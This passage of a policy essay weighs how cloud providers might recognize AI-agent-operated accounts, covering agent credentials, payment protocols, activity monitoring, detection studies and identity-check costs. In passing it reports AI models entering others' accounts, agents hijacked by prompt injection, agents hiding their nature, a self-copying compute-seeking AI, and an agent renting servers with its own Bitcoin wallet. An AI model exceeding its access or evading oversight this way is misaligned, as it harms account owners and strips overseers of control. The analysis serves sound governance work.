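Payment companies have made more progress because merchants lose sales if they refuse every automated buyer and risk fraud if they accept them all. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of a purchase, as *Provable Authority* explains. Mastercard and Ant International have their own. These protocols are partly in use, at least on a small scale. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol* reports that Ant is among the first partners in Mastercard and Visa pilots of card payments by agents.

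On September 10, 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a joint effort on a know-your-agent framework. According to their release, *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (Business Wire, 2026), they "have begun collaboration" on shared principles for identifying agents across their networks, and each network keeps its own checks and decisions. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the work covers payment systems in Singapore and will go through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, notes that the framework does not yet have specifications, governance or a timeline.

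Even a finished framework would only partly meet a cloud provider's needs. The provider could use it to verify that an agent had permission to pay for a server, which would help to identify the customer and establish that software was involved. But the account may last for years after the purchase, and the agent that pays may not be the one that runs the servers. A permission to spend $50 also does not specify who may issue access keys.

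### What the customer file would hold

A provider that accepted agent credentials could treat them as one more way of verifying a customer. Its customer identification program (CIP) would have to specify which issuers the provider trusted, which checks it ran and what it did when a check failed. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft, offers a possible model for the data, with standard fields for an agent's identity, owner, permitted actions and compliance screening. The table shows what the file on the Lisbon company might contain.

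| Entry | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Organization's credential and its issuer | The company's vLEI | Who is responsible |
| Person who signed for the agent | A founder, with a role credential | Who is responsible, and that the company sent the agent |
| Human who answers for the agent | The engineer and a direct telephone number | Who is responsible, and whom to ask about human direction |
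| Agent's identifier | A unique string for this agent | That software operates the account |
| Agent's developer and host | The company behind the AI model, and the company whose servers run the agent | That software operates the account, and who else has records |
| Parent agent, if any | None | Which agent delegated the work |
| Scope | One hosting account, two servers, $50 a month | What the company has allowed the software to do |
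| Issue and expiry dates | January 2 to March 31 | When somebody last granted authority |
| Results of checks | Time and outcome of each revocation check | Whether the authority was still valid |

The provider would still have to collect the company's address, payment details and beneficial owners, unless an issuer had verified those too. It would also have to decide which credentials to keep. Under the IETF draft, an agent may replace its technical credentials very often, so storing each one for two years would soon produce a very large file. Keeping the founder's signed delegation and a log of the checks would probably be enough.

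Such a file would serve the first two senses of "recognize" well, because it would name a responsible party and record that software operates the account, at least when the agent presenting the credential also does the work. It would be weaker evidence that humans still direct the agent.

### Agents that show nothing

An agent trying to avoid detection will not present its own credential. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used other people's accounts, and Perplexity chose not to label its shopping agent's requests. A hacker can also give an agent a human's username and password. NIST's specialists concede that a company dealing with consumers may then struggle to tell the agent from a person.

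Supporters reply that a provider could let agents with credentials through quickly and focus on everyone else. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, is a precedent. It became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a cloud provider may not know that a visitor is an agent, while a browser can always detect whether a site uses HTTPS.

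Tracing may also work without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method based on "canaries", distinctive pieces of text that an investigator puts where an unknown agent will read them. The agent's model provider can then search its records for the canary and find the account behind the agent. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries that depended on meaning instead of exact wording survived paraphrasing, and adversaries who filtered them out made their agents worse at the task. The method depends on the provider's records, so it would probably fail against somebody who ran an open model on private machines. It is also more useful after an incident than at sign-up.

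### Authority without attention

A valid credential shows that somebody granted authority, but that person may have since stopped paying attention. If a founder signed a two-year credential in January, it would still pass every check in December, even if the engineer had left and nobody was reading the agent's reports.

Shorter-lived credentials would narrow this gap. If the credential expired every 90 days and only a human could renew it, the provider would know that somebody had dealt with the agent in that time. If the engineer had signed for the agent, the company could also cancel the engineer's role credential on the engineer's last day, which would invalidate everything that depended on it. The agent would then lose access unless somebody else took responsibility for it.

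However, people may come to approve renewals out of habit. NIST's specialists warn of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading, to keep the work moving. An agent that had taken over the company's keys in September might be able to sign its own renewals. The automatic renewals in the IETF draft can show that a program is running in an approved environment, but not that any human has looked at it. A provider that wanted evidence of human direction would therefore have to record who, or what, approved each renewal. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions similarly told NIST they wanted records that separate human intent from what the agent did.

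### Theft, lending and hijacking

Credentials could also mislead an investigator. An attacker's agent might pose as somebody else's, and Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves. They advise against treating an ID as the only evidence. They also expect some users to lend their IDs, although fear of a damaged reputation may discourage this.

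Good design can make theft harder. Unlike an ordinary access key, which works for anyone who has a copy, a credential tied to a private key is useless without that key. The company can store the private key in hardware that makes it difficult to copy. Giving the credential a short lifetime limits the damage if theft happens anyway.

These measures do not prevent hijacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. The hijacked agent still presents its own genuine credential, so it passes the signature, expiry and revocation checks. Only the credential's scope limits restrict what the attacker can do. If the credential allows two servers and $50 of computing a month, the attacker can use all of it, which may still be enough to scan other companies' networks.

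### The power of issuers and the loss of privacy

Whoever issues credentials can influence which agents get to do business. Ant's protocol includes a proprietary trust rating that controls how much autonomy an agent has, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. If cloud providers relied on ratings like this, a payments company could affect who can rent a server. People who run their own agents could also be excluded, or have to get an ID through a large AI company's system. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated issuer modeled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get HTTPS certificates. That would help with the technical side, but establishing whom an agent works for would be harder to automate.

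Issuers can also be careless. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often ran no checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites research that found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. Audits of issuers would reduce this risk but would need funding.

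The threat to privacy is that others can connect an agent's records. South and colleagues point out that an OpenID provider that handles an agent's logins can see which services the agent uses. Services could also track an agent's ID across websites, much as advertisers track cookies. Either could reveal a company's suppliers and plans. One remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same agent. Another is a credential that lets the agent disclose only the facts a service needs.

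These protections can hide little from a provider checking a customer's identity, because the provider has to learn the customer's name anyway. They could stop providers from matching their records on an agent, but that matching was one of the main reasons for giving agents IDs. Two providers that know an agent by different pseudonyms cannot tell that it has misbehaved on both. An intermediary could link the pseudonyms under a court order, but its records would then be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

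### Accepting credentials and requiring them

Most of these objections are mild if credentials are optional but much more serious if agents must present them. In a voluntary scheme, customers without a credential go through the ordinary checks, while holders get benefits such as a faster sign-up or a higher spending limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly suggests attracting agents to dedicated channels with simpler interfaces and fewer restrictions. Providers could compete over which issuers to accept, and the failure of a bad format or a careless issuer wouldn't lock anyone out of the cloud.

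If credentials were mandatory, a customer who concealed an agent would be breaking a rule, which would give the provider a clear reason to close the account and might help a prosecutor later. But the provider would first have to discover the agent. A thief could avoid the requirement by logging in as a human. Honest customers would have to work out whether a backup script that calls an AI model once a night counts as an agent, and the Lisbon company would have to pay for its identifiers and renewals.

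*IDs for AI Systems* doubts that a universal requirement would be justified, and recommends that agents without IDs still have access to services, with rate limits where the stakes are high. Unsettled standards are another reason for caution, since a regulator that required credentials in December 2026 would have to choose among dozens of drafts. Commerce would also find a mandate on agents hard to enforce abroad. The 2021 order lets it tell US providers what to record, but gives it little power over a company in Lisbon that doesn't disclose its agent.

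## The view that providers should watch what accounts do

An agent that presents no credential still leaves traces in any account it runs, because the provider's systems process each action when it starts servers, issues keys, spends money or contacts other computers. Supporters of monitoring argue that this activity reveals more than identity papers, which describe a customer at sign-up, because it continues for as long as the account does.

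The argument for watching what accounts do predates AI agents. IST's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a thriving criminal market in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts. A stolen account carries its real owner's identity details, so the first warning has to come from what the account does or from a complaint. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, questioned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) whether customer details would help much against attacks, since the information defenders can use depends on the context of each attack. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) considered a rented server less risky than a cheap used computer on open WiFi, because the provider controls the server and can build systems to detect and prevent abuse.

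SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, and other trade associations urged Commerce to focus on deterring abuse instead of checking identities. Cloud companies would save money if Commerce agreed, but the point about stolen accounts is still valid. The OpenAI models that entered other people's accounts are one example.

### The abuse deterrence program

The 2024 proposal already contains a version of this approach. Under § 7.306, which AGORA reproduces in full, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification rules if it ran an abuse deterrence program, meaning a program to detect, prevent and mitigate malicious activity in its accounts. To qualify, a provider would have to:

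1. choose warning signs, or "red flags", that suit the accounts it offers;
2. set up ways to detect these red flags and respond to them;
3. obtain approval from its board or a senior manager, train its staff and oversee its resellers;
4. send Commerce a written description of the program.

The Secretary would consult the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence before deciding whether to exempt a provider. The Secretary would consider whether the provider's program suited its size and products, how well the program could deal with red flags, and how effectively the provider oversaw its resellers. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it joined a consortium that shares tools for spotting abuse. An exempt provider would have to report updates every year, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

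When choosing red flags, a provider would consider risk factors such as the types of account it offers, how customers open and access them, how it monitors them, and its past experience of malicious activity. The proposal lists three categories of red flag:

- suspicious personal information or identity evidence;
- suspicious or anomalous activity in relation to an account;
- notice of possible fraud, abuse or account theft from customers, victims, law enforcement or others.

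The provider could respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, or reopening the account under a new number. It could also refuse, suspend or close an account, accept only trusted payment methods, or notify law enforcement. It could also do nothing if the circumstances justified that.

The exemption would remove the duty to run a customer identification program (CIP) and certify it every year. One paragraph would also remove Commerce's compliance assessments, but another omits them from its list of exempted requirements. The penalties and the reports on AI training would remain. An exempt provider would therefore have only the customer details it collected for its own purposes, such as billing. It might quickly notice that an agent was attacking somebody but still be slow to find out whose agent it was.

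Much about the exemption is unsettled. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce (2024) asked whether it could base exemptions on known security practices, such as keeping better logs of system and network events. i2Coalition welcomed the exemption but wanted a timetable for decisions, examples of red flags and a way to appeal if Commerce revoked it. IST began a study of how such programs and a consortium might work.

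### An agent that does nothing wrong

The proposal defines a red flag as a pattern, practice or activity that indicates possible "malicious cyber-enabled activities", meaning attempts to compromise or impair computer systems or the information on them. The Lisbon company's agent is building a booking site, which involves no such attempt.

Its identity evidence would raise no suspicion, because the company's registration and the founders' passports are genuine. Nobody would have a reason to complain about it. That leaves "anomalous activity", the broadest phrase in the list, since activity can be unusual without being harmful.

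Anomaly detection software typically compares an account with its own past or with similar accounts. When the engineer gave the agent an access key in March, requests may have started to arrive faster, at night and from new addresses, and the software could well have flagged the change. By the summer, however, the agent's habits would have become the account's normal pattern. The activity might not have changed when the engineer left in December and nobody read the agent's reports any more, and by then the software would have been more likely to flag a human who suddenly logged in than the agent.

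A provider could write its own red flag for accounts that an agent opens or runs, because the risk factors include how customers open and access accounts. But this would stretch the definition of a red flag, since using an agent is no more a sign of hacking than using a script.

If the provider did flag the account, its most useful response would probably be to telephone the customer, since an email might reach only the agent. A founder who answers and can explain what the agent is doing provides evidence of human direction that the account's records lack.

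### What a provider can see without reading customer data

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied what information cloud providers collect, using privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. Providers already record customer details, access times, the hardware each customer rents and how long they use it. They also monitor power and network use to keep their services running. They typically design their systems so that they cannot retain or inspect the code and data customers run.

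Providers also handle API calls, the requests that programs send to start a server or change a setting, and Amazon's CloudTrail service logs them. According to *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), such logs record when users logged in and which resources they created or deleted.

The table gives an interpretation of what these signals might reveal about an agent.

| Signal | What an agent might leave | What could leave the same trace |
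|---|---|---|
| Sign-up method | A form completed in seconds, or a sign-up from the command line | A browser's autofill, or a developer's usual tools |
| API calls | Varied commands, with errors and corrections | An engineer learning a new service |
| Timing | Work at any hour, with short pauses | Scheduled jobs, or staff in several time zones |
| IP addresses | Addresses in a data center | A script on a server |
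| Spending | Rapid growth in services the customer has not used before | A product launch, or a thief with a stolen key |
| Further accounts | A new account for each task | A company that separates its teams for security |

The pattern of API calls is probably the most promising signal. If a server fails to start, a simple script stops or repeats the same command. An agent may read the error message, change a setting and try again, but an engineer would do the same. Existing research on API call logs mostly addresses other problems. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) cites projects that match CloudTrail events to known attack tactics, look for anomalies or try to catch dishonest insiders. A method that finds intruders may not be able to distinguish a well-behaved agent from a well-behaved script.

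### Why automation is weak evidence of an agent

With a typical deployment tool, an engineer writes a file describing the servers a company wants, and the tool makes hundreds of API calls to create them. A company may make nearly all its changes this way. A provider that treated automation as evidence of an AI agent would flag many of its largest and most careful customers.

Logging each agent under its own identity would not be enough either. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that such an identity shows which program made a call, but that this is insufficient when the program decides its own actions.

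Agents also write scripts, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. The Lisbon company's agent might spend ten minutes in January writing a backup script that then runs every night for a year. The nightly calls would come from an ordinary script, though no human wrote it and perhaps none knew it existed.

Detecting whether humans direct an agent is harder still. Suppose two companies use the same agent for the same work. At one, a manager reads the agent's report every Friday and would step in if something looked wrong, while at the other nobody opens the reports. The provider's logs could be identical, because the manager reads the reports in an inbox the provider doesn't see. The date of the last human login is weak evidence, since a well-run automated account may go months without one, and an accountant who logs in to download an invoice is not directing the agent.

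### Experiments on websites

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of distinguishing agents from humans by how they use a website. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They ran seven AI browsing agents about 1,000 times each and collected 546 sessions from 56 students.

Their classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movements to identify each agent and tell the agents from the students. It achieved an F1 score of about 0.999, where 1 means that a test finds every member of a group and includes no one else. Technical details of the browser alone gave a score of 0.82. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents. Fayolle and Laperdrix (2026) likewise report in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that network and browser signals distinguished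 all six agents they tested from humans, although some got past every anti-bot system in the study.

Neither result shows that a test can separate agents from scripts. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, included both agents and scripts. They trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude model controlled a browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30 and 39 percent of these sessions as human. When they added a separate category for agents, the new detectors identified every agent session.

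This success is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. The telltale signal came from the software that controlled the browser, and the researchers stress that it is not evidence of reasoning. An ordinary script using the same software might leave the same signal, but the researchers could not determine whether it would, because their bot sessions were synthetic.

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, used real scripts. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, several scripts and three kinds of agent. They trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, rotating the tasks to give 600 test visits. The results varied widely:

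| Classifier | Correct out of 600 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | None |
| XGBoost | 593 | 7 agent visits labeled as scripts |
| Support vector machine | 554 | 46 script visits labeled as agents |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 script visits labeled as agents |

All four classifiers recognized every human visit, but the two weaker ones mistook about 13 percent of the 360 script visits for agents. Agents and scripts built with the same tools also had identical network fingerprints. The researchers consider timing an unreliable signal and call for a larger study.

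They also tested visitors with a question about a passage of roughly 800 words. Eight AI models answered 96.5 percent of the questions correctly, while two simple text-processing scripts answered 21 and 4 percent correctly. A cloud provider could use such a test at sign-up to tell agents from simple scripts. However, a human could presumably pass it too, and a correct answer at sign-up would not show who was running the account months later.

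All these experiments took place on web pages, where a test can observe the mouse, keyboard and browser. They are reasonably good evidence that a provider could detect some agents filling in a sign-up form. They are much weaker evidence that it could detect agents after sign-up, because an agent with an access key can work entirely through API calls, without a mouse or keyboard.

### What false alarms do to a million accounts

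Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, agents operate 10,000 of them, and a test catches 95 percent of the agent-operated accounts. The table compares two assumed rates at which the test wrongly flags the other accounts. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable count of agent-operated accounts.

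| | 5 percent wrongly flagged | 0.1 percent wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-operated accounts flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Other accounts flagged | 49,500 | 990 |
| Total flagged | 59,000 | 10,490 |
| Share of flagged accounts that agents operate | About 16 percent | About 91 percent |

With the 5 percent rate, five out of six flags are wrong. The test also misses 500 agent-operated accounts in both cases.

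Small experiments cannot show that a test is good enough for the right-hand column. The best classifier in Xu and Li's study wrongly flagged none of the 384 visits by humans and scripts. By the usual statistical standard, its true error rate on such visits could still be as high as about 0.8 percent. At that rate, the provider would wrongly flag 7,920 accounts, and only about 55 percent of its flags would be right. The real uncertainty is greater because the visits came from a handful of people and programs.

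The share of correct flags would rise if agents became more common. If they operated 200,000 of the million accounts, about 83 percent of flags would be correct, even with the 5 percent error rate. A provider looking for agents that nobody directs would have a much harder task. If 100 of the original 10,000 agents had no human direction, the 59,000 flagged accounts would include about 95 of them, or roughly one in every 620 flagged accounts.

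How much false alarms matter depends on what the provider does with a flagged account. A short email asking whether an agent runs the account would take most customers a minute to answer, so a provider might accept many false alarms. Suspending 49,500 accounts by mistake would take many working businesses offline.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Governments already rely on private companies such as airlines and banks to watch for breaches of some rules. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could play a similar part in AI regulation by taking on four roles. They would protect AI systems from theft (as securers), track who uses large amounts of computing (as record keepers), check what customers report (as verifiers), and cut off customers who break the rules (as enforcers).

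The proposal concerns the most advanced AI systems. In 2024, training one took tens of thousands of specialized chips, so a provider would need to examine only the few customers who rented that many. It could ask them what they were doing, compare their answers with technical data such as chip and network use, and investigate the doubtful cases. Laboratory tests using similar data had distinguished AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate "may be prohibitively high" in practice if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

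No such size threshold would identify an account operated by an agent. The booking site needs only one or two ordinary servers, and the AI model that directs the agent may run on another company's machines, so to the provider the account would look like any other small website. Asking customers for a declaration and then checking it would suit these accounts better, because customers know whether they use an agent.

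Later research has improved the measurement of workloads without removing this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single advanced chip to distinguish AI training, the running of finished models and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Their method can identify what kind of work a chip is doing, but not who or what ordered it.

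Other work is more cautious about monitoring in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that classifying workloads can be accurate when customers cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who don't. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse of AI would always require enough computing to stand out to a provider. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that providers' role as intermediaries carries over from training AI models to running them, but that they then have to deal with huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs, rather than a few identifiable customers with long jobs. Agent-operated accounts would present much the same difficulty.

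### Privacy and confidentiality

Monitoring also worries customers who have done nothing wrong. A record of API calls can show when a company is preparing a launch, which services it depends on and when its staff work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) has long campaigned to protect metadata, the records about a communication, as well as its content. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, warned that large stores of customer data would attract government orders and hackers. Its comments concerned identity records, but detailed logs of customers' activity would be at least as attractive.

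Supporters can reply that providers already keep much of this information for billing and security. The added intrusion would come from new uses of the data, which a rule could limit. A provider could start with basic account records and look more closely only after a red flag. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring only for riskier ones. In the canary method from *Who Owns This Agent?*, the AI company likewise searches only a narrow period of its logs.

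A provider exempted through the abuse deterrence program would not have to collect passports, which could spare customers one intrusion. ITIF objected that the identification rules would make customers send scans of sensitive documents in an unsecured format. Some customers might reasonably prefer a provider that watches for attacks to one that stores copies of their documents.

The proposal also encourages "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", techniques that let companies compare patterns of abuse without linking the data to particular people. These could help providers recognize an attack that moves between them, but they would not help a provider ask a particular customer about its agent, because the provider would need to know which account was involved.

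A US provider that monitored the Lisbon company's account more closely might also have to justify this under European law. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. They suggest agreements under which providers would report to the government of an allied customer's own country, and the two governments would exchange some information.

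The exemption's wording makes the privacy concern more serious. Commerce would count voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in a provider's favor, which gives the provider a reason to give investigators data that it may legally share but does not have to. The exemption would also lift the rules on CIPs, which contain the main limits on sharing customer records. Other privacy laws would still apply, but § 7.306 does not specify how long an exempt provider may keep its activity logs or who may see them.

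## The view that cloud identity rules cost too much or are easily avoided

Agent credentials would add entries to the customer file that the 2024 proposal describes. Many of the companies that answered Commerce's requests for comment objected to having such a file at all. They argued that identity checks would cost honest businesses a great deal and do little to stop attackers, who could use a stolen identity or rent a server elsewhere. If they are right, adding a question about AI agents to the rule makes little sense.

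### The comments of 2021 and 2024

The Commerce Department received 21 responses to its 2021 request for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, although most expected the costs to be substantial. Some doubted the checks would work, because malicious actors are "savvy enough to avoid identity verification". Others expected foreign customers to switch to foreign providers if Commerce could order US providers to close accounts.

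One supporter was the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and presumably wants to trace people who run pirate sites. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the association read the definition of IaaS broadly enough to cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processors.

Business groups that commented on the 2024 proposal were more hostile. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself, and called KYC costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against abuse at scale. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the rule threatened free speech and commerce online. The i2Coalition also signed a joint letter from several trade associations to the Commerce secretary.

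Both the Chamber and the coalition relied on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president. The working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concludes that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely" to reduce abuse, and the final version kept that finding. The panel had an interest in the matter, since Amazon would have to carry out the checks and a meeting summary from NSTAC (2023) lists executives of Amazon and Broadcom as co-chairs of the subcommittee that worked on the report.

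Identity documents caused particular concern. Providers mostly collect what they need for billing, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers did not build their sign-up systems to examine passports or compare them with live images. The coalition worried about people under repressive governments, who may use US services because they can do so privately. Nearly all these users are foreign persons, so the rule would fully apply to them, and a provider that could not verify them might have to turn them away.

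### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated the cost by multiplying hours of staff time by wages. It assumed that 20 firms would each check 100 new accounts a year in its low case, and that 1,837 firms would each check 1,000 in its high case. After adding the cost of writing and updating the programs, certifying them every year and dealing with foreign resellers, Commerce put the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The table compares its main assumptions with the figures the coalition offered in reply.

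| Item | Department of Commerce | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | More than 17,000 in the closest census category |
| New accounts per firm each year | 100 to 1,000 | Many more, since nearly 200 million websites are live |
| Setting up a program | 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440 | A year of engineering and upwards of $1 million for a smaller company |
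| Checking one customer | 20 minutes, or $39 | 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500, based on a survey of banks |

The upper estimate of 1,837 firms is little more than a guess. Commerce counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The cost estimate covers only staff time. A provider would also need software, secure storage and probably an outside company to verify documents, and it might lose customers.

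The coalition's figures also have problems. The 200 million figure is the number of websites worldwide, not the number of new accounts that US providers open in a year. The $1 million figure comes from one unnamed member. Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, conducted the bank survey. A bank's review of a corporate client also usually goes well beyond the identity check that Commerce had in mind.

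Even on Commerce's numbers, the checks look expensive for the kind of account an agent might open. The $39 covers only the check. Dividing the total cost by the number of new accounts gives about $93 an account in the high case and $135 in the low one. A small server may rent for $5 a month, so the $39 alone would take up nearly eight months of revenue. Cloudflare's free 60-minute accounts would bring in no revenue to cover it. A provider could save money by automating the check, or by reusing its file when the same customer's agent opened a second account.

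The cost looks worse if the purpose is to recognize agents. In the earlier illustration, a provider had a million accounts and agents operated 10,000 of them. If every account needed a $39 check, the provider would spend $39 million, or $3,900 per agent-operated account, and the resulting records would not show which accounts those were. This comparison is a little unfair because the checks would also help investigators trace human hackers. But Commerce could not estimate that benefit because it lacked data on how many attacks involve rented servers.

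### Which services count

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the definition of IaaS depends on the phrase "not predefined" software, which is left unexplained. It feared that the rule could cover blogging platforms and shared folders of family photos. The preamble also lists "proxy services" as IaaS. If these include virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic from others on the same connection, people would have to identify themselves to buy a service that protects their privacy.

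This is a good objection to the proposal's wording, but better drafting could address it. The coalition itself suggested more precise definitions, along with safe harbors, which are steps that would guarantee a provider's compliance. However, agents increasingly put programs online through services that manage the server for them, and a definition narrowed to traditional rented servers would leave those accounts out.

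The coalition's legal objection would be harder to resolve by redrafting the rule. The emergency powers behind the rule concern transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The coalition argued that if providers must check every customer to find the foreign ones, the rule in effect regulates dealings between Americans, which Congress did not authorize. A new rule that made providers ask every customer about AI agents would be more exposed to that challenge than the 2024 text.

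### Customers who might leave

A foreign company can avoid the checks by renting from a provider outside the United States. The coalition expected large corporate customers to be the most likely to leave, because they would have to reveal who owns them and keep that information up to date. Some NSTAC briefers thought Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most, especially in developing countries. Others warned that Europeans might see the checks as a new American surveillance program. Allison and Triolo mention a report to the French president in which AI experts raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

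Nearly all of these claims are predictions. The closest thing to evidence is an account from one NSTAC briefer, who said another government's KYC requirements had significantly affected the briefer's business in that country. One company's experience is not enough to estimate how many customers US providers would lose, but some loss is plausible because the checks add work and a competitor abroad may not require them.

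### Two kinds of support

Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took seriously the risk that providers would lose customers, but still supported part of the rule. In their comment to Commerce, they called customer identification an important step "despite its limitations", and recommended that the department go ahead with it while working with providers to keep the cost down. They wanted Commerce to delay the reports on AI training until allies had adopted similar rules, because AI developers might otherwise move to foreign providers. President Trump has since removed the basis for those reports, which leaves roughly the part of the proposal that CSET supported.

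In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks only for customers who use enormous amounts of computing, starting at about the level needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. A provider can work out how much computing a customer uses from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip and knows how fast the chips are. It would not have to look at the customer's code or data. The rule would have applied to only a handful of AI models in 2023, and mainly to providers that could easily afford the checks.

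This design addresses most complaints about cost. A blogger would stay far below the threshold, and $39 is negligible compared with a training run that cost an estimated $50 million. But rough arithmetic shows that the design would do almost nothing to help recognize agent-operated accounts.

Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of outside estimates for training GPT-4. Dividing the threshold by the number of operations a customer runs per second gives the seconds needed to reach it. The speeds below are round figures and assume the machines run continuously at full capacity.

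| What the customer rents | Operations per second | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A small server | 10¹¹ | About 3 million years |
| One advanced AI chip | 10¹⁵ | About 300 years |
| Eight advanced AI chips | 8 × 10¹⁵ | About 40 years |
| 25,000 advanced AI chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | About five days |

The Lisbon company's booking site belongs in the first row, but if the company also ran its own AI model, it might need the second or third. Even the DN42 agent's bill was less than 1/7,000 of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

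Lowering the threshold would not help much. To include a small server within its first month, Commerce would have to set the threshold at around 10¹⁷ operations. Nearly every cloud customer would then need a check, making the rule as broad as the one the trade groups opposed.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They call for measures to ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But they designed their threshold to catch training, and a copy of a finished model only has to run, which it could do for decades on eight chips without triggering a check. An agent could also spread its work over many small accounts. To detect this, providers would have to recognize that the accounts belong to one customer, and Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may limit how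 much information competing providers can share.

### The agent with its own Bitcoin wallet

Some companies rent out servers for cryptocurrency and ask for little or no identity information. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly rented a server from one of them. According to *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the agent was built on the OpenClaw software. It set up a second agent on the server and bought that agent access to an AI model, paying for both the server and the access from its own Bitcoin wallet. The article says no human approved the purchases or "even knew it was happening".

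That last claim is doubtful. The story comes from a report by Alby, which makes Bitcoin wallets, and MEXC describes the report's author as an AI. In a post promoting the story, Alby (2026) called the case an "experiment" and told readers that everyone could now build Bitcoin apps. The notes to a podcast episode, *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, describe the experiment as a project of Roland Bewick, an Alby developer. So somebody at Alby evidently set the agent up to try this, even if nobody approved each payment. Alby also had a commercial reason to overstate the agent's independence, because agents that pay in Bitcoin need wallets.

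The purchases are easier to believe, because they required only a host that accepted payment without asking for a name, and several kinds of software could have placed the order. An investigator who started from that server would have found a payment from a wallet but perhaps no customer. The public knows who was behind the agent only because Alby advertised it.

The 2024 proposal would have forbidden such a sale in some circumstances. A US host could not have relied on the wallet alone to identify a foreign customer, and a foreign host that resold US servers would also have needed an identification program. But Commerce could not have required anything of a foreign host that owned its machines.

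### How much lies beyond the rule

Allison and Triolo attribute two-thirds of the $180 billion cloud market to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Other US providers, such as Oracle and IBM, have part of the rest, which suggests that less than a third of the market by revenue would be outside the rule's direct reach.

However, revenue is a poor guide to where agents are. A million servers at $5 a month would bring in $60 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of that market. Hosts with a tiny share of revenue could therefore hold a very large number of small accounts. The Department of Commerce seems to have understood this about small domestic firms. It considered exempting them to save them money but decided against it because attackers could have used the exempt firms instead.

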